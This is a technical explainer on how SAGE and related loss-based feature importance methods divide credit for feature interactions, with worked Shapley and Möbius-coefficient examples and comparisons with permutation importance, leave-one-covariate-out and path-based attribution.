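# Feature interactions in loss-based importance: how SAGE and related methods credit joint contributions to predictive performance

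## Predictive power, interactions and the problem of one score per feature

Feature importance methods rank the inputs, or features, of a predictive model by how much each one matters. A model might predict a target such as a house's sale price from features such as its size, age and location. Many commonly used models, including neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to tell from the fitted equations which features matter most. An importance method gives each feature one number, and software usually draws the numbers as a bar chart.

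Loss-based importance methods score a feature by how much worse a model's predictions become when the feature is removed. Scientists use these scores to learn which measurements carry information about an outcome, and engineers use them to choose which inputs to keep.

Features often contribute to predictions jointly, though, and then it is unclear how to divide the credit among them. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are each poor predictors of price alone, but together they specify a location, which is highly predictive. Ocean proximity is useful by itself but is unnecessary if the model already has the coordinates. An ordinary importance chart has one bar for each feature, which does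 not show whether the feature is useful by itself or in combination with others.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) is a widely adopted response to this difficulty. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* as a score that accounts for interactions by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join the model.

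### Risk and predictive power

The features are $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$, the target is $Y$ and the model is $f$. A loss function $\ell(f(X), Y)$ measures the error of a single prediction. For numerical targets, the usual choice is squared error, $(Y - f(X))^2$. For classification, it is often cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the class that occurs. The average loss over the population is the model's risk.

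Now suppose the model has access to only some of the features, a subset $S$. Covert and colleagues define the restricted model as the average of the full model's predictions over everything that is missing, given what is known:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

With no features at all, the restricted model is a constant, the mean prediction. With all of them it is $f$ itself. The predictive power of $S$ is the drop in risk that comes from knowing $S$:

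$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)].$$

The empty set therefore has predictive power zero, and the full set has the whole improvement that the model achieves over a constant guess.

The same paper also has a version without the subscript, $v(S)$, which does not refer to any particular model. It compares the best possible constant with the best possible predictor built from $X_S$. The two versions agree when $f$ is the optimal model. Under squared error the optimal predictor is the conditional mean of the target, and predictive power then takes a compact form, which König and colleagues use throughout:

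$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]).$$

This is the part of the target's variance that the features in $S$ explain.

Real models fall short of the optimum, and the gap can be much larger for interactions. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) simulated outcomes made up entirely of products of features, plus noise. Three popular packages for boosted decision trees missed, on average, 40 to 55 per cent of the outcome's variance over and above the noise. Two tabular foundation models (pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training) missed 22 and 27 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent when the outcome was a weighted sum. An interaction that a model never learned counts towards $v$ but adds nothing to $v_f$, so a low score can mean either that the feature is unhelpful or that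 the model fits poorly.

### Three ways to remove a feature

Most trained models require a value for every input, so an analyst cannot leave one blank. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods partly by how they remove a feature, with approaches ranging from setting it to zero to blurring part of an image. Loss-based methods mostly rely on three approaches.

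Marginal removal fills in the missing features with values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features, and averages the resulting predictions. This takes little computation because any row of the data set can supply the values. But it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a longitude from one coast and a latitude from another that together place a house in the sea.

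Conditional removal draws the missing values from their distribution given the known ones, as in the definition of $f_S$ above, so the combinations stay realistic. However, it requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones for every subset, which is hard to do well.

Refitting avoids the need to fill in values for the features outside $S$. The analyst trains a new model on the features in $S$ alone and compares its risk with that of the original. This requires a training run for each subset, and the resulting score describes the training procedure more than any single trained model.

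*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common shorthand for the first two conventions, calling marginal removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data". SAGE is defined with conditional removal, but the sampling algorithm in the original paper draws from the marginal distribution. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the scores closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in each feature.

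The disagreement disappears when features are independent, because the known values then carry no information about the missing ones, so marginal and conditional removal are the same operation. Refitting also gives the same result if the models are optimal. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that, under squared error or cross-entropy, the best refitted model makes the same predictions as the best full model after conditional removal.

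### Importance for predictions, importance for performance

Some importance charts show how much a feature changes the model's output, which can be measured without labels, rather than how much it improves predictions. An example from Ewald and colleagues shows the difference. Let $X_1$ and $Y$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model return $X_1$ as its prediction of $Y$. All of the variance in the output comes from $X_1$, so a variance-based score assigns all the importance to this feature. But its predictive power is negative, with $v_f(\{1\}) = -1$, because a constant guess of 0 has a risk of 1 and the model has a risk of 2.

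Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, keep the two questions apart as a "sensitivity game", whose payoff is the variance of the restricted model's output, and a "risk game", whose payoff is performance. (A game, in this branch of mathematics, is any rule that assigns a payoff to each group of players; here the players are features.)

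The name of a method or package is not a reliable guide to which of the two a chart reports. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, point out that the Shapley-based scores in the R package vip summarise importance on the scale of the predictions, not the loss. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives the name SAGE to a game that scores each subset by the squared distance between the restricted model's output and the full model's, without using the target. The difference is harmless if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error, because $v(S)$ is then exactly the variance of the restricted model's output, and results about splitting variance carry over to performance. Otherwise, a reader can tell which kind of importance a chart reports by checking whether the calculation uses the target.

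### What an interaction is

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a simple example of an interaction. The two features are fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The target $Y$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

Knowing only the first bit does not help predict $Y$, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best guess remains one half, with a squared error of one quarter, the same as with no information. The same is true of the second bit alone. With both bits the error is zero, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1/4$. The features are independent of each other, and each is independent of the target. A method that tests features one at a time would therefore discard both, even though together they determine the target.

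A function of two features contains an interaction if no sum $a(x_1) + b(x_2)$ can reproduce it. Most interactions are less extreme than XOR. With logical AND, for example, $Y$ is 1 only if both bits are 1. No sum of single-feature functions equals AND, but a sum can partly approximate it, because a 1 in either bit makes $Y = 1$ more likely. König and colleagues define the pure interaction as what remains after subtracting the best additive approximation. For AND that approximation is $X_1/2 + X_2/2 - 1/4$, and the remainder is $(X_1 - \tfrac12)(X_2 - \tfrac12)$. The variance of the target is 3/16, of which each bit contributes 1/16 and the pure interaction contributes the other 1/16. For XOR the best additive approximation is a constant, so the pure interaction accounts for all of the variance.

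A product in a formula therefore does not by itself measure interaction. With bits coded 0 and 1, AND is $X_1X_2$, but two thirds of its variance comes from the effects of single features. How much of a product's variance is pure interaction depends on how the features are distributed, including their means.

### Decomposing the function

The same subtraction works for any number of features. The functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term in all the features:

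$$f(x) = g_\varnothing + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + g_{1\dots d}(x).$$

Any function can be cut up like this in endless ways, and the decomposition is only useful once a rule fixes the terms. When the features are independent there is a natural rule with an explicit formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948:

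$$g_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T].$$

For a pair of features, the formula takes the average prediction given both, subtracts the average given each one alone, and adds back the overall mean, because the two subtractions remove it twice. The alternating signs therefore leave only what is specific to the pair.

When the features are independent, every term except the constant has mean zero, both overall and when averaged over any one of its features with the others held fixed. The terms are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. They are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of the model's output is the sum of their variances. When features are correlated, the variances no longer add up this way, and the terms need a different construction.

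### Decomposing the predictive power

The decomposition above splits a function. An importance score has to split a list of payoffs, one for each subset of features, and the same alternating sum does that job. The Möbius coefficient of a subset, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a pair this is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, the predictive power of the two features together minus what each has alone. For larger sets it is the part of the payoff that appears only when every member is present and that no smaller group accounts for. Adding the pieces back up recovers the original payoffs:

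$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

Fumagalli and colleagues note that $m$ is the only set of coefficients with this property. A positive coefficient indicates synergy, and a negative one indicates redundancy. If a data set contains the same informative column twice, each copy alone has as much predictive power as both together, so the coefficient of the pair is negative.

With independent features, an optimal model and squared error, the two decompositions meet. Averaging over the missing features wipes out every term that involves one of them, so the restricted model $f_S$ is just the sum of the terms $g_T$ with $T$ inside $S$. Those terms are uncorrelated, and hence

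$$v(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} \operatorname{Var}(g_T), \qquad m(S) = \operatorname{Var}(g_S) \text{ for every non-empty } S.$$

Each interaction in the function then corresponds to exactly one term in the decomposition of performance. That term equals the interaction's variance, so it is never negative. The problem of one score per feature arises even in this setting, which is the most favorable one for an importance method.

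### A worked example

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + 2X_2X_3 + 3X_1X_2X_3.$$

The model is exact, so $f(X) = Y$, and the loss is squared error. A product of these features is also $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The formula is therefore already its own functional decomposition, and the variance of each term is its squared coefficient. The four variances are 4, 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 18, the variance of $Y$. The decomposition has no main effect of $X_3$ and no term for the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$.

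| Known features $S$ | Restricted model $f_S$ | $v(S)$ | $m(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | $2X_1$ | 4 | 4 |
| {2} | $X_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | $2X_1 + X_2$ | 5 | 0 |
| {1,3} | $2X_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| {2,3} | $X_2 + 2X_2X_3$ | 5 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | $2X_1 + X_2 + 2X_2X_3 + 3X_1X_2X_3$ | 18 | 9 |

The three-way term is larger than usual, which makes the differences between methods easy to see in whole numbers. On the data sets and models that Ferrere and colleagues tried, main effects and pairwise terms often captured most of the variance in the output.

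$X_3$ adds nothing to a model with no other features or to one that has only $X_1$, but it adds 4 units to a model that has $X_2$ and 13 to a model that has both. The contributions of the other two features also vary. $X_1$ adds 4 units to every subset except the pair $\{2,3\}$, to which it adds 13, and $X_2$ adds between 1 and 14. Covert and colleagues observe that a feature has an unambiguous importance when its contribution is the same whichever other features the model has. If that were true of all three features here, one number per feature would reproduce the whole table, but their contributions vary, so no three numbers can.

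An importance chart can look the same with and without interactions, which is a practical problem for its readers. Suppose a method gives the three features in the worked example bars of length $a$, $b$ and $c$, which add up to 18. The outcome $\sqrt{a}\,X_1 + \sqrt{b}\,X_2 + \sqrt{c}\,X_3$, which has no interactions, would have an identical chart, and for that outcome the bars would be a correct and complete description. Dropping $X_3$ would then reduce accuracy by $c$ units, and measuring $X_3$ alone would increase it by $c$ units. In the worked example, dropping $X_3$ reduces accuracy by 13 units and measuring it alone adds nothing. A reader who wants to save money by measuring fewer features needs to know which case applies, and cannot tell from the chart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using a global Shapley score to select features, because counterexamples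 show that the axioms behind the score do not guarantee a good selection.

Running a second method does not solve the problem, because the two methods can rank the features differently. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model explains 90 per cent of the variance in the test data. The data scientist then computes importance in two ways. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values and measures the rise in loss, while leave-one-covariate-out refits the model without the feature. The two methods rank the features differently, largely because some features are correlated. But Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that interactions can produce different rankings even among independent features. In the table above, $X_3$ has no standalone predictive power and ranks last on that measure, but it ties with $X_1$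 when features are ranked by the loss from dropping them.

Every method that gives one score per feature has to assign the interaction terms to features, leave them out, or count them more than once. In the worked example, 4 of the 18 units belong to $X_1$ and 1 belongs to $X_2$, but the remaining 13 belong to no single feature.

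## How SAGE divides an interaction among its features

In the worked example, $X_3$ adds 0, 4 or 13 units of predictive power, depending on which features the model already has. SAGE combines these contributions into one score with the Shapley value, an averaging rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Covert and colleagues apply this rule to a game in which the features are the players and predictive power is the payoff.

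### Averaging over orders

The calculation starts from a model with no features, which predicts a constant. Features then join one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in $v_f$ when it joins. A feature's SAGE value is its average credit over all possible orders. Many orders give a feature the same set of predecessors, so the average reduces to a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S) \big].$$

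Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The weights make every size of $S$ from 0 to $d-1$ equally likely, and every subset of a given size equally likely.

Three features can join in six orders. The credits below come from subtracting neighbouring values of $v$ in the worked example.

| Order of joining | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
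|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The credits of $X_3$ are 13, 0, 13, 4, 0 and 0, which average 5. Every row sums to 18 because every order starts with a constant guess and ends with the model's full performance. The three averages therefore also sum to 18.

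SAGE values do not change if an analyst re-expresses a feature without losing information, for example by replacing a gene count with its logarithm and adjusting the model to match. They are averages of scores for individual examples, because the loss is an average over examples. If the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, no SAGE value is negative. Under cross-entropy, each value is then how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the target, averaged over different sets of other known features. A poorly fitted model can produce negative values, which mean that using the feature makes the model's predictions worse on average.

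### Equal shares of every interaction

The Möbius coefficients explain where the 5 units of $X_3$ come from. The predictive power of a subset is the sum of the coefficients $m(T)$ for all sets $T$ inside it. As features join one at a time, $m(T)$ enters the total at the moment when the last member of $T$ arrives, and that last member receives all of it. In a random order, each of the $|T|$ members is equally likely to be last. On average, then, each member receives an equal share:

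$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

This identity holds for any payoff, so it does not depend on the loss function or on whether the features are independent. It gives the worked example a second solution:

| Set $T$ | $m(T)$ | Share of $X_1$ | Share of $X_2$ | Share of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 4 | | |
| {2} | 1 | | 1 | |
| {2,3} | 4 | | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
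| Total | 18 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

SAGE values therefore include every interaction contribution but do not show any of them separately. Interactions account for all 5 units of $X_3$'s score and 3 of the 7 units of $X_1$'s score, but a reader cannot work out either fact from the scores 7, 6 and 5 alone.

SAGE also splits the interaction equally in the two logical functions from the previous section. For XOR, the pure interaction is worth 1/4, so each bit receives 1/8. For AND, each bit receives its own 1/16 plus half of the interaction's 1/16, which makes 3/32. Negative coefficients are split equally too. If two columns are identical, their pair has a negative coefficient, and after the split each column receives half of the predictive power it has alone.

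### What "accounting for feature interactions" means

Covert and colleagues describe SAGE as a method that quantifies predictive power "while accounting for feature interactions". The phrase refers to the subsets of features used in the calculation. They group loss-based methods into three families. The first, which includes permutation feature importance and leave-one-covariate-out, removes a single feature from the full model. The second tests each feature alone. The third, which includes SAGE, considers all subsets, and is the only family they credit with accounting for interactions.

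That claim is narrower than it may seem, since a method can consider every subset without reporting which features interact. The paper also uses "interaction" more broadly than the definition of a pure interaction does, to mean any departure of $v$ from additivity, whether it comes from synergy in the function or redundancy in the data. One of its examples is a pair of perfectly correlated features, which both look unimportant if an analyst removes them one at a time but need not interact in the model.

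The paper makes the idea precise by defining additive importance measures. A method belongs to this class if the sum of its scores over a subset approximates the predictive power of the subset. SAGE values are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that minimise a weighted squared error over all subsets:

$$\sum_{S} w_{|S|} \Big[ v_f(S) - \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j \Big]^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{d-1}{s\,(d-s)} \binom{d}{s}^{-1}.$$

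The weight $w_s$ depends only on the subset's size $s$. Its denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so these two subsets have infinite weight and the approximation must match their values exactly. Among the other subsets, the smallest and largest have the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

SAGE is thus the best additive stand-in for a payoff that is not additive, under this particular weighting. The best available fit can still be a poor one. In the worked example all six intermediate subsets have equal weight, and the fit looks like this:

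| Subset | Actual $v(S)$ | Sum of SAGE values | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| {2} | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| {3} | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| {1,2} | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| {2,3} | 5 | 11 | 6 |

The sum of SAGE values overestimates the predictive performance of every incomplete subset, because each feature's score includes a share of interactions that contribute nothing until all of their members are present. The scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to 13 of the 18 units, but keeping only those two features yields 5.

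### The original experiments

Covert and colleagues tested how well such forecasts work on five data sets. They drew 5,000 random subsets of features for most data sets and 1,500 for the MNIST handwritten digits. They then retrained a model on each subset and measured the correlation between the model's performance and the total importance of the subset's features. The comparison below includes permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out, and a score based on models with one feature each.

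| Data set | Features | Model | SAGE | Permutation | One feature alone | Leave one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | Boosted trees | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike rental | 12 | Boosted trees | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit default | 20 | Boosted trees | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 50 | Logistic regression | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
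| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three of the five data sets and came close on the other two. But its advantage over permutation importance, which needs only one removal per feature, was never more than 0.003. High correlations are also easy to achieve in this test, because the subset sizes were drawn uniformly at random and larger subsets tend to have both a higher total score and better performance. The test also doesn't isolate interactions. The breast cancer model, for instance, is a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of single genes before converting the sum into probabilities. The results support SAGE as a reasonable summary of predictive power, but they are weak evidence that it divides interactions better than other methods do.

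A second experiment used the scores to select pixels in MNIST. The authors retrained models on the highest-ranked pixels, hoping for high accuracy, and on the lowest-ranked pixels, hoping for low accuracy. SAGE was best at finding important pixels, while scores from single-pixel models were best at finding unimportant ones. Leave-one-covariate-out produced meaningless scores, because removing any single pixel hardly affects the performance of a retrained network.

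The SAGE paper also used the method to find faults in data. It shifted the month by one in the test set for the bank marketing model, and in other versions converted call length from minutes to seconds or hours. Accuracy fell each time, and the SAGE value of the corrupted feature changed enough to identify it. The division of interactions matters less here because the score is used only to locate a problem in one column.

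### The same split in sensitivity analysis

Statisticians averaged over feature orderings long before SAGE. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to Kruskal (1987) and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), who used it to divide the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors.

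Researchers in sensitivity analysis, which studies how a function's inputs contribute to variation in its output, arrived at the same rule. The functions they study are often computer simulations, and there may be no separate target to predict, so the payoff is that of the sensitivity game described earlier. In 2014, Art Owen connected the Shapley values of this game to the Sobol' indices, the field's established measures. Song, Nelson and Staum published a sampling algorithm for these values in 2016 and called the values Shapley effects. Covert and colleagues point out that SAGE produces Shapley effects if the target is the model's own output and the loss is squared error.

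When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect is the variance of its main effect, plus half the variance of each of its pairwise terms, plus a third of the variance of each of its three-way terms, and so on. This value lies between the input's first-order Sobol' index, which counts only the main effect, and its total index, which counts the full variance of every term that involves the input. In the worked example, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0, a Shapley effect of 5 and a total index of 13 (before the usual division by the total variance).

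### The axioms behind equal shares

The equal split of the $\{2,3\}$ interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$ comes from the Shapley value's axioms, and nothing in the data requires it. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the standard theorem that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies efficiency, null player, symmetry and linearity.

Consider a game with a single interaction, in which the payoff is 4 units when both $X_2$ and $X_3$ are present and zero otherwise. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 4. The null player condition gives zero to $X_1$, which never changes the payoff. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that make equal contributions to every subset, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ receive 2 units each. The full game in the example is a sum of games like this one, so by linearity its scores are the sums of their scores.

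The symmetry axiom therefore makes the shares equal, and dropping it produces a different division. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders that place causes before their effects. If an analyst has reason to put $X_2$ before $X_3$ in every order, three of the six orders remain, and the scores become 7 for $X_1$, 1 for $X_2$ and 10 for $X_3$. The pairwise interaction now goes entirely to $X_3$, because $X_3$ always completes the pair. The score of $X_3$ doubles even though the model and the data are unchanged. Fumagalli and colleagues accordingly treat how to weight higher-order interactions as a separate choice from how to remove features.

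Kumar and colleagues criticize linearity, which they call additivity. They argue that the sum of two games has little meaning of its own, and they cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without the axiom, other rules are possible, such as one that gives zero to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. In the worked example, that rule assigns 6 units to each feature.

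This objection has less force for SAGE than for explanations of single predictions. The sum of two games has a clear meaning when the payoff is a loss, because losses add across examples. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier evaluated by cross-entropy on two data sets, where linearity means the scores for the pooled data are the sums of the separate scores.

The Shapley value can also be proved unique without assuming linearity. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) presents a proof by Young that replaces linearity and the null player condition with marginality. Under marginality, a feature that makes the same contributions in two games must receive the same score in both. A rule that divides the total equally among the features violates this condition. For the outcome $2X_1 + X_2$, it gives $X_1$ a score of 2.5, and for $2X_1 + 3X_2$, it gives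 $X_1$ a score of 6.5, although $X_1$ adds exactly 4 units to every subset in both cases. Most people who want a score for $X_1$ would reject such a rule, which makes marginality easier to defend than linearity.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the equal shares themselves. If a model multiplies independent features that each have mean zero, every feature receives the same share of every prediction, regardless of its value or typical size. Such scores are useless to someone who wants to know which change in the inputs would move the prediction most.

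For predictive performance, however, splitting a product equally is reasonable. Suppose $Y = X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ is $+10$ or $-10$ and $X_2$ is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Neither feature predicts anything without the other, and their difference in size is only a matter of units. Since the two features are interchangeable as sources of information about $Y$, an unequal split would need a reason from outside the game, such as their cost or causal order.

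The averages are harder to defend as interpretable quantities. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means and why importance should be additive when features interact. Kumar and colleagues similarly doubt that an average over all comparisons is a sensible summary, since each comparison corresponds to a different question. In the worked example, $X_3$ has a score of 5, although it always adds 0, 4 or 13 units. The score has an exact meaning, half of one interaction plus a third of another, but a reader needs the Möbius coefficients to see it. Kumar and colleagues later proposed "Shapley residuals" to measure what the additive scores leave out.

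### Choosing features by their scores

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, construct small counterexamples in which the Shapley axioms work against choosing the right features. The equal split alone is enough to cause trouble. Take three independent features that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let

$$Y = 2X_1 + 3X_2X_3.$$

The main effect of $X_1$ is worth 4 units and the interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$ is worth 9, so the SAGE values are 4, 4.5 and 4.5. An analyst who can measure only one feature and follows the ranking will choose $X_2$ or $X_3$ and gain nothing, whereas choosing $X_1$ would gain 4 units. If the analyst can measure two features, the ranking correctly selects $X_2$ and $X_3$, which together are worth 9. The best choice depends on how many features the analyst can measure, which a fixed ranking cannot reflect.

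One possible reply is that SAGE is designed to divide credit, not to select features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues note that selection methods return a set of features rather than a share for each feature, so the Shapley axioms do not apply to them directly. Selection methods satisfy conditions similar to symmetry and the null player axiom, but seem to have no counterpart to efficiency or additivity. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a setting where the players are training examples. It states that equitable scores are not necessarily good for selection, though equity still helps prevent poor examples from getting inflated scores.

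Not all critics accept this separation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which concerns explanations of single predictions, argues that if the scores do not track which features are relevant, it is hard to interpret them in a way that would not mislead a decision maker. It adds that earlier authors justified Shapley values partly by promising that a feature without influence scores zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes a related problem, that scores based on predictive power can be nonzero for irrelevant features. With an optimal model, this requires correlation between features, whereas the counterexample above does not.

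The separation is logically sound but less clear in practice. Covert and colleagues used feature selection on MNIST to show that SAGE is effective, and it worked well there. A high SAGE value is a reason to examine a feature, but deciding whether to keep it requires checking $v$ for the subsets under consideration.

### A path-based alternative

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, divides a model's performance without removing any features. The method starts from a prediction that is already a sum of components, $\hat y = \sum_j \hat y_j$, each with mean zero. In a linear regression, each component is a coefficient times a centred feature. Under squared error, the improvement over a constant guess is

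$$\Delta = 2\operatorname{Cov}(y, \hat y) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat y).$$

Doubling the prediction doubles the first part of this expression and quadruples the second. Euler's theorem, a result about functions that scale in this way, divides each part exactly among the components. The contribution of component $j$ is

$$C_j = 2\operatorname{Cov}(y, \hat y_j) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y, \hat y_j),$$

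and the contributions sum to $\Delta$. Hentschel shows that a Shapley split gives the same numbers if the players are the components and the payoff is the improvement from adding up a subset of them.

A product term can be a separate component. The formula in the worked example has four terms, and their contributions are 4, 1, 4 and 9, the same as the Möbius coefficients. This division reports interactions separately, whereas SAGE merges them into the features' values. However, Hentschel acknowledges that the division depends on how the analyst writes the model. For example, if logical AND is written as the single product $X_1X_2$, it is one component and receives the full 3/16 of the variance, even though only a third of that is pure interaction.

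Many models do not come as a sum of convenient components, and a user may want scores for features anyway. Hentschel's framework then calls for a path integral, which follows the model from a baseline to the actual prediction and adds up each feature's contribution to the falling loss along the way. The result for a product depends on the path. Suppose that it is a straight line from the mean of every feature to the observed values, and let $Y = X_1X_2$, with independent features of mean zero and an exact model. At a fraction $t$ of the way, both features have reached $t$ times their final values, so the prediction is $t^2y$ and the remaining error is $(1-t^2)y$. The contribution of each feature is

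$$\int_0^1 2(1-t^2)y \cdot ty \, dt = \frac{y^2}{2}.$$

The two features share the product equally, as they do under SAGE. For a product of $k$ different features, the same calculation gives each feature $1/k$. It also reproduces the scores 7, 6 and 5 in the worked example.

SAGE and the straight-path attribution no longer agree when one feature enters the product with a higher power. Let $Y = X_1^2X_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal, so $Y$ has variance 3. The straight path assigns 2 units of this variance to $X_1$ and 1 to $X_2$, because $X_1$ appears twice in the product. SAGE reverses these scores. Since $X_1^2$ averages 1, the best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $X_2$ itself, which explains 1 unit, while $X_1$ alone explains nothing. The other 2 units are pure interaction, which SAGE splits equally, so $X_1$ scores 1 and $X_2$ scores 2.

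The path-based scores also change with the scale on which a feature is recorded. If the model for $Y = X_1X_2$ receives the cube root of $X_1$ and cubes it internally, the straight path assigns three quarters of the variance to that feature and one quarter to $X_2$. The information and the predictions are unchanged, and SAGE still gives each feature half. This is a serious disadvantage of the path rule for anyone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the target.

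Hentschel's main argument for the rule is that SAGE evaluates a model on artificial inputs, where its behaviour may be unreliable, while the Euler decomposition uses only realised predictions. This is an advantage when the components are available, but a smaller one when a path has to pass through a nonlinear model, since the intermediate points can be artificial too. In the worked example, the features take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, but the path runs through every value between 0 and those endpoints.

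Hentschel found that the two methods produced nearly identical scores for a ridge regression on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, but materially different scores for a logistic regression on census incomes. Both models add up the effects of single features before making a prediction, so neither comparison tests how the methods divide credit for a product of features.

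## How other importance measures count the same interaction

The three-way interaction in the worked example contributes 9 units of predictive power, and SAGE credits 3 of them to each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Methods that test one feature at a time leave the 9 units out of every score, while methods that remove one feature at a time include all 9 in each feature's score.

In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) show that three choices define a large family of importance scores: which model behaviour to explain, how to remove features, and how to weight each subset's payoff. The family includes scores that were developed without game theory in mind. SAGE, permutation feature importance and leave-one-covariate-out all explain the loss over a data set, so they differ only in how they remove features and weight subsets.

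### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues sort the weightings into three kinds. A feature's pure effect is what it adds to a model with no other features, and its full effect is what it adds to a model that already has all the others. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages over everything in between. Each is a different sum of the same Möbius coefficients:

$$\begin{aligned}
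\text{pure}_i &= v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) = m(\{i\}), \\
\text{partial}_i &= \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}, \\
\text{full}_i &= v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because $v(D)$ is the sum of all the coefficients and $v(D \setminus \{i\})$ is the sum of those for sets without $i$. Subtracting leaves the coefficients for all sets that contain $i$, each counted in full.

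Single-feature models, which Ewald and colleagues call leave-one-covariate-in, measure the pure effect, and SAGE measures the partial effect. Three methods measure the full effect: leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which refits the model without the feature; permutation feature importance (PFI), which shuffles the feature's column; and conditional permutation, which replaces the column with draws from the feature's distribution given the other features. These draws stay plausible but carry no extra information about the target. Under squared error, both kinds of permutation usually give twice the full effect, as explained below.

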